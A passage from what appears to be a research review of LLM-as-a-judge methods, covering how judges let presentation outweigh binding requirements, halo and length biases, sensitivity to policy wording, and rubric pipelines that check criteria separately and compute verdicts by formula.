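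However, the rule in this experiment told judges to decline to choose, rather than to let one criterion decide. Nobody in the study told a judge that harmlessness was binding and then checked whether a more helpful answer could still win. Doing so would directly test the soft-constraint fallacy. Given the existing result, plainly stating that harmlessness is binding would probably help a great deal, but a judge might find it easier to decline than to choose an answer that looks worse.

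*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) compares human and AI annotators to judges in court, who need discretion when principles conflict. It distinguishes consensus, where at least one principle favors an answer and none opposes it, from conflict, where principles favor different answers, and indifference, where no principle favors either answer. Under conflict, someone has to decide which principle matters more, so choosing either answer is a legitimate use of discretion, whereas going against a consensus is arbitrary.

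The judge in RubricBench's planet example had discretion if the rubric included an item about explanation, because the criteria then conflicted. If the rubric had no such item and the answers were otherwise equal, the judge's choice was arbitrary. If the rubric marked a requirement as hard, the judge could be at fault for overriding it. Buyl and colleagues mention that departing from a fixed ranking of principles could also count as arbitrary, though they don't measure this.

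One study measured how people use their discretion in two datasets of human safety preferences, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-4o assessed each pair of answers against 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". The principles conflicted in only 15 to 20 percent of pairs. When the principles agreed, people went against the consensus 28.9 percent of the time in HH-RLHF and 14.4 percent in PKU-SafeRLHF, although some of these cases may be GPT-4o's errors rather than theirs. In HH-RLHF, no principle prevailed in all its conflicts with the others, so these choices give no example of a requirement that always decides the outcome.

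Such data reflects priorities even though nobody wrote them down. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) points out that if annotators repeatedly favor helpfulness over a competing principle, they are treating helpfulness as more important in practice. Annotators' priorities also differ. On 7 of the 23 MultiPref conflicts, raters who agreed about every criterion still chose opposite winners. This did not happen on any of the pairs where one answer dominated or the two were level.

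Benchmarks with a single correct label per pair penalize a judge that resolves an open conflict differently from the annotator, although the rubric permits both choices. This can also affect which judge a developer picks. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) reports that common validation methods select a judge that performs 34 percent worse than the one chosen by a method that allows several correct ratings. Labels for each criterion would help, and Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) collected them for judges of images and text in *Multi-Crit*. These labels reveal conflicts that a single overall preference would hide, such as when one response has better logic and the other has fewer invented details.

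RubricBench's rubrics are meant to contain only essential conditions, but when Zhang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 574 of the human-written items for necessity, from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (essential), the average was 3.83, and 10.1 percent of the items received a 1. One model's ratings aren't decisive, but they suggest that the human rubrics mix essential items with optional ones. If so, a judge that treated every item as binding would also make mistakes, and it couldn't tell from the checklist which items are essential.

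Judges pick a side partly because of the output format. When Xu offered a panel of fact-checking judges only "supported", "refuted" and "not enough evidence", the panel picked a side on 88.7 percent of the claims with conflicting evidence. With "conflicting" as a fourth option and detailed instructions for using it, the rate fell to 18.7 percent. A judge that has to answer A or B, as in RubricBench, can't report that the rubric leaves the matter open.

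In some cases, though, the judge is clearly at fault. The six models without reasoning had a complete rule, exact findings and a label for conflicts, but still named winners. Xu's four newer judges also chose winners despite an instruction not to. Both sets of judges ran with reasoning off or minimal. With reasoning on, explicit violations became rare but still occurred. In a larger MultiPref test of 700 pairs, Qwen3-8B reported a conflict in 196 outputs and broke the rule by naming a winner in 7 of them. Qwen3.8-27B reported 146 conflicts and named no winner in any of them.

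A judge may choose when told not to because standard training and evaluation score an admission of uncertainty the same as a wrong answer, so a model gains by guessing. Xu mentions this possible cause but doesn't test it. It fits the results on conflicts, but it doesn't explain why a judge would prefer the answer with the better explanation.

In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), changing the rubric affected verdicts more than changing the judge. The study applied several rubrics to 24 correct and 48 flawed reports. Depending on the rubric, the same judge passed from about 4 to 96 percent of the correct reports, while three different judges using the same rubric mostly agreed to within a few percentage points. A model wrote one of the rubrics, then revised it after labeled examples showed that advice on fixing a problem was optional. The differences between rubrics support blaming the rubric,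 but the study measured how strict each rubric was overall, not whether judges traded one item for another. Improving a rubric can also have a smaller effect. In *PReMISE* (2026), selecting rubric items for how well they fit human preferences raised judges' accuracy from 65.0 to 68.6 percent.

### Stating the trade-off in advance

A rubric author can settle which items matter most by labeling them. *KWBench* (2026), a test of professional problem-solving, gives every task five mandatory criteria, five good-to-have ones and five ideal ones. Labels don't settle what the items mean, however. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a rubric for political bias with terms such as "legitimate viewpoints", which different traditions understand differently, so the judge has to pick one reading.

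Rubric writers who don't want to rank criteria strictly can set a range of acceptable weights instead. Pan and colleagues tested this on HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared answers on task performance, communication, interaction, and trust and safety, and then picked an overall winner. Dominance alone settled 78.0 percent of 30,425 comparisons, and its verdicts contradicted people's clear preferences 0.9 percent of the time. Next, they required each weight to lie between 0.2 and 0.4. An answer that leads on three criteria and trails on one then always wins, because the three together weigh at least 0.6 and the fourth at most 0.4. This settled another 756 comparisons, and the new verdicts contradicted people's clear preferences 3.9 percent of the time.

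A third version allowed trust and safety a weight of up to 0.55. If an answer is worse on safety and better on everything else, its lowest lead is now 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.1, so the rule gives no verdict. That happened in 238 comparisons. The published totals imply that people clearly preferred one answer overall in 225 of these, and that in 211 they chose the answer that was worse on safety.

These people weren't necessarily excusing a violation, because a response can be somewhat worse on safety without breaking a safety rule. But if a developer tuned the weights to match their overall choices, the protection for safety would look like a mistake and be removed. Human preferences can show which trade-offs people usually accept, but the rubric's author has to decide separately which requirements should be open to trading.

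## Why explanation, clarity and structure sway the overall verdict

When a judge counts criteria, any soft merit can help outweigh a hard requirement, but the merits that do so are often matters of presentation. In RubricBench's planet example, the judge chose the incomplete answer for its "better diagnosis/explanation". RubricBench exaggerates the pattern because it deliberately includes pairs in which the worse answer looks better. But people also let their general impression of a person affect how they rate that person's individual qualities, an effect psychologists have studied for over a century.

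### The halo effect in people and in LLM judges

The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson defined the halo effect as "the influence of a global evaluation on evaluations of individual attributes" (quoted in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, 2024). Edward Thorndike described the effect in 1920, and the early textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* gives some of his figures. When one judge rated 137 aviation cadets, the ratings for intelligence correlated with those for leadership (0.58), character (0.64) and physique (0.51). Intelligence has little to do with physique, so the judge had probably formed a general opinion of each cadet and let it influence every rating.

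Correlated scores alone don't prove a halo, because good qualities often occur together. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, therefore estimated the score to expect from an essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and each criterion's difficulty, and subtracted it from the actual score. The measure of halo is how strongly the remainders correlate across criteria, which they do if a judge who is unexpectedly generous to an essay on one criterion is also unexpectedly generous on the others. For 12 judges grading 977 Portuguese essays on five criteria, the correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. Grading each criterion in a separate call roughly halved it for a group of six cheaper judges.

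When Sunkavalli compared trained human raters with LLM judges on the same English essays, the people showed at least as much halo. On one set of essays, the correlation was 0.19 for the median LLM judge and 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the other set, it was 0.37 for the median judge and 0.53 and 0.59 for the human raters. Sunkavalli considers the comparison unresolved because the same people showed correlations of only 0.00 to 0.26 in an analysis that left out the LLM judges.

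Some judges distinguish between criteria fairly well. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 score 1,600 news summaries on one criterion at a time. Human experts had distinguished between coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance, while crowd workers had rated the four almost interchangeably. The models' scores were closer to the experts' pattern than to the crowd's, though they didn't reproduce the experts' pattern.

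A halo effect can make a judge mark a failed hard requirement as met. In the soft-constraint fallacy, though, the judge records the failure, so its general impression of the response can only have affected how it went from its findings to the verdict.

### How much of the verdict a judge's own scores explain

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, examined that step on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. The judge compares a model's answer with a baseline model's answer. It rates the pair on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, considers how much each should count for the task, and gives an overall verdict. Feuer and colleagues call the share of the verdicts' variation that the five criterion scores can explain *schematic adherence*. To measure it, they fit the formula

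o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + … + β₅f₅ + ε

Here o is the overall verdict, f₁ to f₅ are the judge's criterion scores, the βs are the weights that best fit its verdicts, and ε is the error. The fit is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (total squared variation in o)

which is 1 if the formula predicts every verdict and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average. A second formula adds squares and products of the scores, to allow for criteria that interact. Schematic adherence is the higher of the two R² values.

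| Judge | R², weighted sum | R², with squares and products | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.74 | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.52 | 0.55 | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning | 0.46 | 0.48 | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, no reasoning | 0.37–0.38 | 0.39–0.40 | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning | 0.26 | 0.29 | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, no reasoning | 0.07–0.10 | 0.10–0.13 | 87–91% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges don't follow their rubrics. This is one possible reading, but the judges were instructed to choose weights to suit each task. If a judge puts correctness first for a calculation and style first for a poem, no single set of weights can reproduce both verdicts, and the difference is counted as unexplained. A judge that properly treated correctness as a pass/fail requirement could also fit the formula poorly, because such a requirement isn't a weighted sum. A judge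 that always gave style four times the weight of correctness would have perfect schematic adherence, however many correct answers it rejected. The measure therefore shows whether verdicts follow one fixed formula, not whether a judge trades away requirements.

Missing scores are another possible cause, but they probably don't explain much of the result. When the software couldn't find a score in the judge's output, it recorded "no preference". This affected 13 to 17 percent of DeepSeek-R1-32B's scores without reasoning, and under 0.1 percent of GPT-4o-mini's. QwQ-32B without reasoning had 5.2 percent of its scores missing in one setting and 0.8 percent in another, yet about 60 percent of its variation was unexplained in both.

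The judges' scores on the five criteria were also so closely correlated that the criteria behaved almost like one, with rank correlations above 0.93 for most pairs. Feuer and colleagues call this *factor collapse*. Some of the correlation is probably genuine, although it looks like a halo effect. The models being judged ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to a version of GPT-4, and a much better model is likely to be better on every criterion. The criteria also overlap by definition, since the prompt's description of correctness includes following the user's instructions on style and formatting. Without human scores for each criterion, we can't tell how much of the correlation comes from the judges. Scoring the criteria separately changed the scores greatly but left the ranking of the models largely the same.

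A halo effect can't explain both results. If one general impression determined the criterion scores and the verdict, the scores would predict the verdict very well, but DeepSeek-R1-32B's scores hardly predicted its verdicts. Shifting weights, presentation or chance could have influenced the verdicts, and the analysis can't separate these. The problem wouldn't be visible on a leaderboard, because after Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, which summarize each model's wins and losses in one number, the criterion scores explained 99.8 percent of the variation in those ratings.

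### Telling the judge to put accuracy first

If judges favor presentation because they haven't been told that accuracy matters more, a prompt that ranks accuracy first should change many verdicts. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) tested this in October 2026, using GPT-4.1 to judge answers that GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini gave to 500 Arena-Hard prompts. The standard prompt includes instructions to correct mistakes and to consider whether the answers are helpful, relevant, concise and, where needed, creative, but it doesn't rank these qualities. Yorke's alternative requires the judge to rate a correct answer above a more helpful but less correct one. It lists being "well-organised and easy to follow" under helpfulness, so organization can't outweigh correctness.

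Yorke also repeated every setup unchanged. Rerunning the standard setup changed the outcome (a win for either model or a tie) on 21.2 percent of prompts, even though the software was set to minimize randomness. The accuracy-first outcomes differed from the standard ones on 26.9 percent of prompts, 6.7 points more than the average for unchanged reruns of the two setups. Most of these changes were into or out of a tie. The winner reversed on 5.1 percent of prompts, about 3 points more than in unchanged reruns. The models' overall scores barely changed because the changes in outcome went in both directions.

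So leaving the criteria unranked probably didn't often make polish outweigh accuracy, at least for this judge and this pair of models. The effect could also be small because GPT-4.1 missed the errors, in which case telling it to prioritize accuracy wouldn't help. Stating a rule had a much larger effect in the experiment by Pan and colleagues, where the judges received the findings on each criterion and only had to combine them. Yorke had no correct labels for most of the prompts, so the results don't show whether the accuracy-first verdicts were better.

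Answers to one programming task could be checked against its three worked examples. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three and o3-mini's passed them, but under the standard setup the judge gave the failing program a decisive win. With the accuracy-first prompt, the judge chose the working program. However, it also chose the working program when the standard setup was repeated unchanged three months later, so the first verdict may have been chance.

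Other changes to the instructions had very different effects. When Yorke asked for the verdict without any reasoning, outcomes differed from the standard ones on 41.6 percent of prompts, mainly because ties rose from 18.5 to 43.5 percent. That version also dropped the instructions to write a reference answer and correct mistakes, so the missing reasoning may not be the cause. When the judge was told that the prompts were coding tasks, the rate of changed outcomes was only 3.8 points higher than for reruns, and most of the increase came from mathematics prompts, for which the description was wrong. In an earlier set of runs, Yorke used ten tests to check whether answer length and formatting were related to the changes. None was significant after correction for multiple testing, but Yorke doesn't rule out style as a cause.

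### Length and style in newer judges

Early studies reported that LLM judges strongly preferred long or polished answers. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), an earlier paper led by Feuer, judges' style scores for different models correlated perfectly with the models' overall scores, while conciseness scores correlated only weakly. Models that write better may also be more accurate, so this correlation doesn't show that style determined the verdicts.

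Length bias varies widely among newer judges. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured a length bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, though they warn against generalizing from one rubric and one way of measuring length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested padded answers and found that the Gemini Pro, Flash and Llama judges preferred them, with bias scores from +0.24 to +0.44. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and Claude leaned toward the shorter version at −0.12. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all the judges usually preferred the longer one, as they should.

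Reasoning before the verdict can also reduce the effect of length. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, had another model lengthen the worse answer in each pair. Qwen 3 4B, a small judge, was 73.9 percent consistent without reasoning and 83.5 percent consistent with it.

Presentation can hide an error from a judge. In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewrote flawed mathematical solutions to imitate the style of the official solution without improving their content. They counted a rewrite as successful when a judge that had correctly located the error beforehand no longer did. The method worked particularly well in mathematics, which they attribute to judges overvaluing formulaic phrases such as "therefore". These judges missed the error, so they weren't trading correctness against presentation.

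### Where the pull may come from

One proposed source of this preference is the human ratings used to train language models. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) had one group of annotators mark specific errors and another rate overall quality. The overall ratings gave too little weight to factual errors, and preliminary evidence suggested that training on such ratings makes a model's answers more assertive. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluating chatbot answers confused correctness with depth, and all of them gave a high depth score to an answer that was far too exhaustive for the problem.

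There is therefore some evidence that human ratings reward polish. A model trained on those ratings would plausibly favor polish when it judges other answers, but this is still a conjecture. Testing it would require training otherwise identical judges on ratings that do and don't reward polish, which none of these studies did.

Judges may also favor familiar phrasing, which has low perplexity, meaning that a model assigns it high probability. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found that the summaries GPT-4 rated highest had lower perplexity than those experts rated highest. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar bias even on criteria such as data coverage, where wording shouldn't matter. These are correlations in older models, and they don't show that familiar wording causes a judge to excuse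 a failed requirement.

Another explanation is that prompts ask which answer is better without specifying what "better" means. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz et al., 2025) tested how much more detailed prompts help. When the prompt asked only for a quality score, GPT-4 Turbo's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.414. Naming the criterion raised the correlation to 0.468, and adding a full rubric raised it only to 0.469. Like Yorke's result, this suggests that vague prompts cause some of the disagreement with people, but that longer instructions won't remove most of it. Neither study tested a prompt that described a requirement as binding.

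The last explanation is that a judge can notice presentation, such as headings and a confident tone, just by reading the answer, but may have to count words, trace code or look up a fact to find a violated requirement. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judges agreed with one another more on criteria with explicit signals, such as whether a model had refused a request. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because judges can agree and all be wrong.

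*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. Its judges compared answers to questions about images. The text alone was enough to tell which answer was more informative, but checking which was correct required the image. In the original data, the more informative answer was wrong in 32 percent of pairs, and the judges were right more than 65 percent of the time. When the researchers raised that share to 50 percent, accuracy fell to slightly above random guessing. The judges had apparently been relying heavily on informativeness.

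This helps explain why judges miss violations, but not the soft-constraint fallacy. Once a judge has written that an answer fails a requirement, the failure is as visible as the headings. Something else must then lead the judge to excuse it, such as a learned preference for good explanations or the lack of a rule against letting other strengths make up for a failed requirement.

### When explanation should count

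A judge that ignored explanation would judge most answers poorly. A clear account of why some code failed can help a programmer avoid the same mistake. When two answers both meet the requirements, the one with the better explanation is often the right choice. Yorke found three prompts on which both models' answers passed the available checks and differed mainly in presentation. Picking a winner on those prompts isn't wrong in itself, although the winner changed with the setup.

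A good explanation can also be evidence that an answer is correct. A judge that can't run a program may reasonably trust it more if it comes with a coherent diagnosis of the bug. Once the judge has established that the program fails, the diagnosis is no longer evidence that it works. The diagnosis may still help the reader, and the judge can give credit for that if the requirement that the program work is tradeable. But if the requirement is binding, giving enough credit to reverse the verdict is an error.

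## Checking requirements one at a time and computing the verdict outside the judge

The easiest safeguard against that error is to add a few sentences to the prompt that mark certain requirements as binding and explain what happens when an answer fails one. A stronger safeguard is to have the judge only check requirements, one at a time, and have a program compute the verdict.

### Stating the priority in the prompt

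*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides rubrics into hard rules, which are explicit requirements from the user's prompt, and principles, such as sound reasoning or a coherent style. Its judging prompt tells the judge to check compliance with a "Gatekeeper Criterion" first and then pick the winner. RubricBench's pipeline appears to come from this project, but the judging prompt that Zhang and colleagues print has no gatekeeper step.

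*CDRRM* (2026), another method for generating rubrics, states the priority more explicitly. Its prompt defines principles as "Subjective criteria used only when hard rules cannot fully distinguish" the answers, which describes a lexicographic order. However, this definition is in the prompt for the model that writes the rubric, so the judge would need the same instruction.

Liu and colleagues compared a Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judge with and without a model-written rubric. The rubric raised accuracy on RewardBench 2's exact-constraint questions from 13.2 to 42.5 percent. Average accuracy across all ten test sets rose from 64.9 to 71.3 percent, but accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 89.6 to 79.6 percent. The comparison adds both a rubric and a new procedure, so it doesn't show how much the gatekeeper step contributes. Qwen-3-8B, a small model, got 8.1 percent on the exact-constraint questions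 when it was only prompted to write and apply its own rubrics, while a version trained on the OpenRubrics data got 34.4 percent.

Stronger label instructions helped Xu's fact-checking judges a great deal, so a plain priority rule is probably worth adding. But the judge still has to apply the rule itself and can fail to follow it.

### Changes in wording that shouldn't matter

Relying on wording also means that a verdict can change when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, measured this in judges that read a record of an AI agent's actions and a written safety policy, then answer "safe" or "unsafe". The researchers rewrote the policy with different sentence structure, with synonyms, or with the exceptions moved from the individual rules to a section at the front. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite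 kept the policy's force, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default and threshold.

Two other changes did alter the meaning. One softened "must not" to "should avoid", and the other replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks. The table shows how many verdicts changed. The middle two columns give percentage points above the rate at which verdicts changed when the researchers reran the same prompt.

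| Judge | Same prompt again (%) | Exceptions moved | "Must not" softened | Strict policy made lenient (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 61.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0 | 9.1 | −2.5 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 6.6 | 6.1 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 59.0 |

Moving the exceptions was the most disruptive of the equivalent rewrites for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Restructuring sentences had an even larger effect on Gemini 3 Flash, at 10.4 points. Making the policy lenient changed between 32 and 71 percent of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. These figures don't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that judges respond to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength". The judges clearly follow the content of the policy, and its layout has a smaller, unwanted effect.

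The "must not" column is the most useful for anyone who writes hard requirements. Softening the verb changed no more verdicts than moving the exceptions did, except in the frontier judge, where neither change had much effect. The lenient policy also explicitly changed the threshold, for example from "any violation" to "clear and significant violations". This suggests that writing "must" in a criterion may have little effect by itself, and that an author should also state the consequence of failing it. The study tests this only indirectly, though, because it had no soft qualities competing with the rules.

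GPT-5.6-sol, the only frontier model, changed its verdict no more often after an equivalent rewrite of the policy than after a rerun. Weng and colleagues still rate it "Fragile", partly because 31 percent of its changed verdicts were on clear-cut cases with equivalent policies. But half of the relevant cases were clear-cut and three of the five rewrites were equivalent, so about 30 percent of random changes would fall in this group. The rating probably reflects rerun noise.

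A stable verdict can also be wrong. In one of the study's examples, an agent correctly refused a clearly illegal request, but the judge labeled its behavior unsafe on every run. With the exceptions moved to the front of the policy, the judge labeled it "safe", which looks correct.

### From rubric to verdict, step by step

To avoid relying on the judge to apply a priority rule, a pipeline first splits the rubric into single checks. "Contains no nuts and gives exact quantities" has no good yes-or-no answer for a recipe that does only one of the two. *QUBRIC* (2026), a method for writing rubrics used in training, adds that a check should contain the knowledge needed to apply it. Its example is a question about why water expands when it freezes. A judge can easily tell whether an answer mentions hydrogen bonding, but a criterion that requires "a scientifically accurate explanation" leaves the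 judge to work out what is accurate. Similarly, "contains no almonds, walnuts, hazelnuts or marzipan" is easier to apply than "is safe for someone with a nut allergy", though the rubric writer has to think of every ingredient to list.

Next, the judge receives the task, the answer and one criterion, and returns a finding with a quotation from the answer. A program can confirm that the quoted words appear there. This catches invented evidence, but it helps much less with prohibitions, where the dangerous error is an undetected violation. A judge checking for nuts can quote "100 g ground almonds" if it finds them, but if it misses them, it reports that there are none and the program has no quotation to check.

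Code should replace the judge for any requirement that a program can check from the answer's text alone. One test item in *MCJudgeBench*, a benchmark of judges, asks for two sentences without the letter "e", and the response ends with "a lone tree". A one-line program will find this violation every time. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, give their judge, ReVeR, a Python interpreter for checks such as word counts, forbidden terms and file formats. The stronger model that produced ReVeR's training examples ran a program in 58.9 percent of its judgments. Code has limits, though. If the requirement is a recipe without nuts, a search for "nut" would wrongly reject a recipe with nutmeg and accept one with almonds.

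Finally, a formula turns the findings into a verdict. ReVeR scores each hard rule as 0 or 1 and each principle from 0 to 100, and computes

S = number of hard rules met + (average principle score) / 101

The second part is always less than 1, so no amount of quality can make up for a failed hard rule. In the recipe example, the nut-free cake meets the hard rule and half of the soft criteria, so it scores 1 + 50/101, or about 1.50. The almond cake meets all the soft criteria but fails the hard rule, so it scores 100/101, or about 0.99. Other formulas would treat the failure differently, but the judge still couldn't disregard the almonds after recording them.

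ReVeR, with 4 billion parameters, predicted human preferences more accurately on average than rubric-based pairwise judges twice its size. Its lead was clearest on instruction following, where exact constraints are common. The systems also differ in their rubrics and training data, so computing the verdict with a formula may explain only part of the lead.

A computed verdict often disagrees with people. When Liu and Wang built their training set, the stronger model wrote a rubric for each of 41,388 pairs and judged each answer separately. The scores favored the answer that people had rejected in about 20 percent of pairs. Some of these reversals must come from wrong findings or poor rubrics. Others could come from people preferring the better explanation to the answer that met more requirements, in which case the computed verdict may be correct. The counts don't distinguish between these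 cases.

### RULERS and Autorubric

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RULERS*, built a pipeline of this kind for grading essays and summaries. A model first converts the rubric into a fixed checklist, which then stays identical for every text. The judge scores each item 0, 1 or 2 and quotes supporting sentences, and a program looks for the exact quotations in the text. With μ as the average item score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and S as the top grade, the program computes

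grade = 1 + (S − 1) × μ

and rounds the result. If there are too few valid quotations, it caps the grade. A last step, calibration, uses essays graded by people to adjust the grades to human standards.

Hong and colleagues measured agreement with human graders on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, RULERS reached 0.73 on one set of argumentative essays, compared with 0.56 for grading each trait separately and 0.43 for giving a single overall grade. RULERS did about as well when the order of the rubric's criteria was reversed, whereas overall grading became much worse. Fixing the checklist in advance therefore reduces the sensitivity to wording that Weng and colleagues found, although any quirk in the fixed wording will affect every text.

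Most of the agreement depends on the calibration, without which the score on those essays fell from 0.73 to 0.26. Removing the fixed checklist or the quotation check lowered agreement by only 0.01 to 0.05 across the three datasets. So RULERS is good evidence that judges need to be calibrated to how generously humans grade, but much weaker evidence that checklists and quotations make them more accurate.

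RULERS doesn't protect hard requirements either. The judge can't trade criteria against each other, but the formula does so by averaging the item scores. An essay graded from 1 to 6 that gets full marks on three items and zero on the fourth has μ = 0.75 and a grade of 4.75, which rounds to 5. The cap applies only when quotations are missing. Even then, the calibration step combines the scores for different traits by regression, so a high score on one trait may partly offset a cap on another.

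The same is true of the weighted sum in Autorubric. Its judge answers "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess" for each criterion and must give a reason. The developer decides how to score criteria the judge can't assess, which matters a lot for a hard requirement. Rao and Callison-Burch skipped such criteria in their benchmark runs. If a judge couldn't tell whether the second cake contained nuts, skipping that criterion would leave only the four soft ones, all met, and the cake would get a perfect score. Autorubric can also count an unassessable criterion as failed, and ReVeR always does so for hard rules.

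Autorubric reports how accurate the individual findings are. On answers to university chemistry questions, a Gemini 3 Flash judge agreed with the teaching assistants on 78.0 percent of 819 yes/no decisions, and on 80.7 percent after it saw five graded examples. An older, much smaller model trained on this task reached 86.8 percent. On reports by AI research tools, two different judges agreed with each other on 78.5 percent of the criteria.

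A third test, CHARM-100, has 100 invented chatbot conversations, some of which are natural and well written but factually wrong. Gemini 3 Flash judged factual accuracy correctly in 87 percent of them, so good writing didn't usually mislead it when it judged accuracy alone. Its scores were still too generous overall.

### How often single checks are right

A judge can have high accuracy and still miss violations. In *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026), judges labeled 653 constraints as met, partly met or not met. Each judge labeled all of an answer's constraints in one call, with the full list in view. People had labeled 555 as met, 33 as partly met and 65 as not met. A judge that always answered "met" would be right 85.0 percent of the time, and only three of the eleven judge settings did better. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 85.8 percent.

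The judges did very well on satisfied constraints, less well on violated ones and worst by far on partly met ones, which they usually labeled as met. The figures for violated and partly met constraints are rough because there were only 98 of them in total. Passing partial compliance is the wrong way to err on a hard requirement. For example, a recipe with no nuts in the cake but flaked almonds on top partly avoids nuts, and a judge that labels this "met" has passed a dangerous answer. Rubric authors can reduce the risk by stating in the criterion that partial compliance counts as failure.

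Newer judges do much better when they check one criterion at a time. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, collected 2,458 such checks in a benchmark called RuVerBench. Some cover research reports, and others cover the full record of a coding agent's work, which averages 49,400 tokens. Each score is the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet criteria, so a judge that always answers "met" gets 50 percent.

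Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best judge for reports, scoring 94.7 percent, and GPT-5.4 was the best for coding, scoring 89.4 percent. Human annotators, compared with the final labels, averaged 94.5 percent on reports and 90.5 percent on coding. The best judges are therefore about as reliable as a trained person on these tasks, at least for clear criteria, since Peng and colleagues removed criteria that were ambiguous or combined several conditions.

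Judges commonly erred by accepting partial evidence as full compliance or by adding demands that the criterion didn't contain. In an example based on a real case, a user asked a coding assistant to paste a secret key. The criterion was that the assistant must not reveal its hidden instructions. The assistant rightly refused to share the key, but cited the hidden rule as its reason. The judge marked the criterion as met because the assistant had "refused to reveal secrets".

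This judge was given only one criterion, so it couldn't have traded one criterion for another. It still gave credit for something the assistant did well that was unrelated to that criterion.

Telling judges to be strict does not help every judge. An instruction to accept only explicit and complete compliance raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 8.5, but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. These figures come from a fifth of the benchmark, so some of the difference may be due to chance. Developers would have to test the instruction on the judge they use.

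### Does judging criteria separately improve the findings?

The largest reported benefit is in *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which compared checking each criterion in a separate call with checking the whole checklist in a single call. For each judge, the table gives the average of its accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet criteria.

| Judge | Reasons before answering | One criterion per call (%) | Whole checklist in one call (%) |
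|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | yes | 82.2 | 70.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 75.5 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | yes | 77.4 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | no | 69.0 | 61.0 |

Separate calls improved accuracy by 7 to 12 points in every row, and reasoning added about as much. But some of the gain from separate calls probably comes from how Pan and colleagues built the benchmark, which favors that method. To save money, they first had four models judge whole checklists and discarded every criterion on which all four agreed, so at least one model had misjudged each remaining criterion in that step. They then took the correct labels for the easier part of the benchmark from separate calls on which all four models agreed.

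A comparison without this filter found almost no benefit. In September 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch (*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*) ran three inexpensive LLM judges both ways on 5,003 human-labeled judgments in nine sets. In both modes the judge returned a separate finding for every criterion. Of the 27 comparisons, 16 showed the two modes to be within 5 points of each other, 7 were inconclusive, and 4 showed a clear difference, two in favor of each mode. On the two sets with only yes/no criteria, which most resemble hard requirements, all six comparisons were within the 5-point margin.

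In the same study, Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether separate calls correct the judges' worst mistakes. The study was mainly about decision models, classifiers that return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. They took 84 judgments that one of these models, Jev, had gotten wrong with the most confidence. The LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0 percent of the time with separate calls and 96.8 percent with whole rubrics. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, about half of their answers would have matched Jev's.

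Separate calls did not help with these errors. The errors are an unusual sample, because another model had already got them confidently wrong, and most come from graded scales for qualities such as grammar and helpfulness. On the full set, switching between whole-rubric and separate calls changed 12 to 24 percent of each judge's answers. In a smaller sample, repeating the whole-rubric calls changed 7 to 14 percent. The two modes don't make identical errors, but neither is consistently better.

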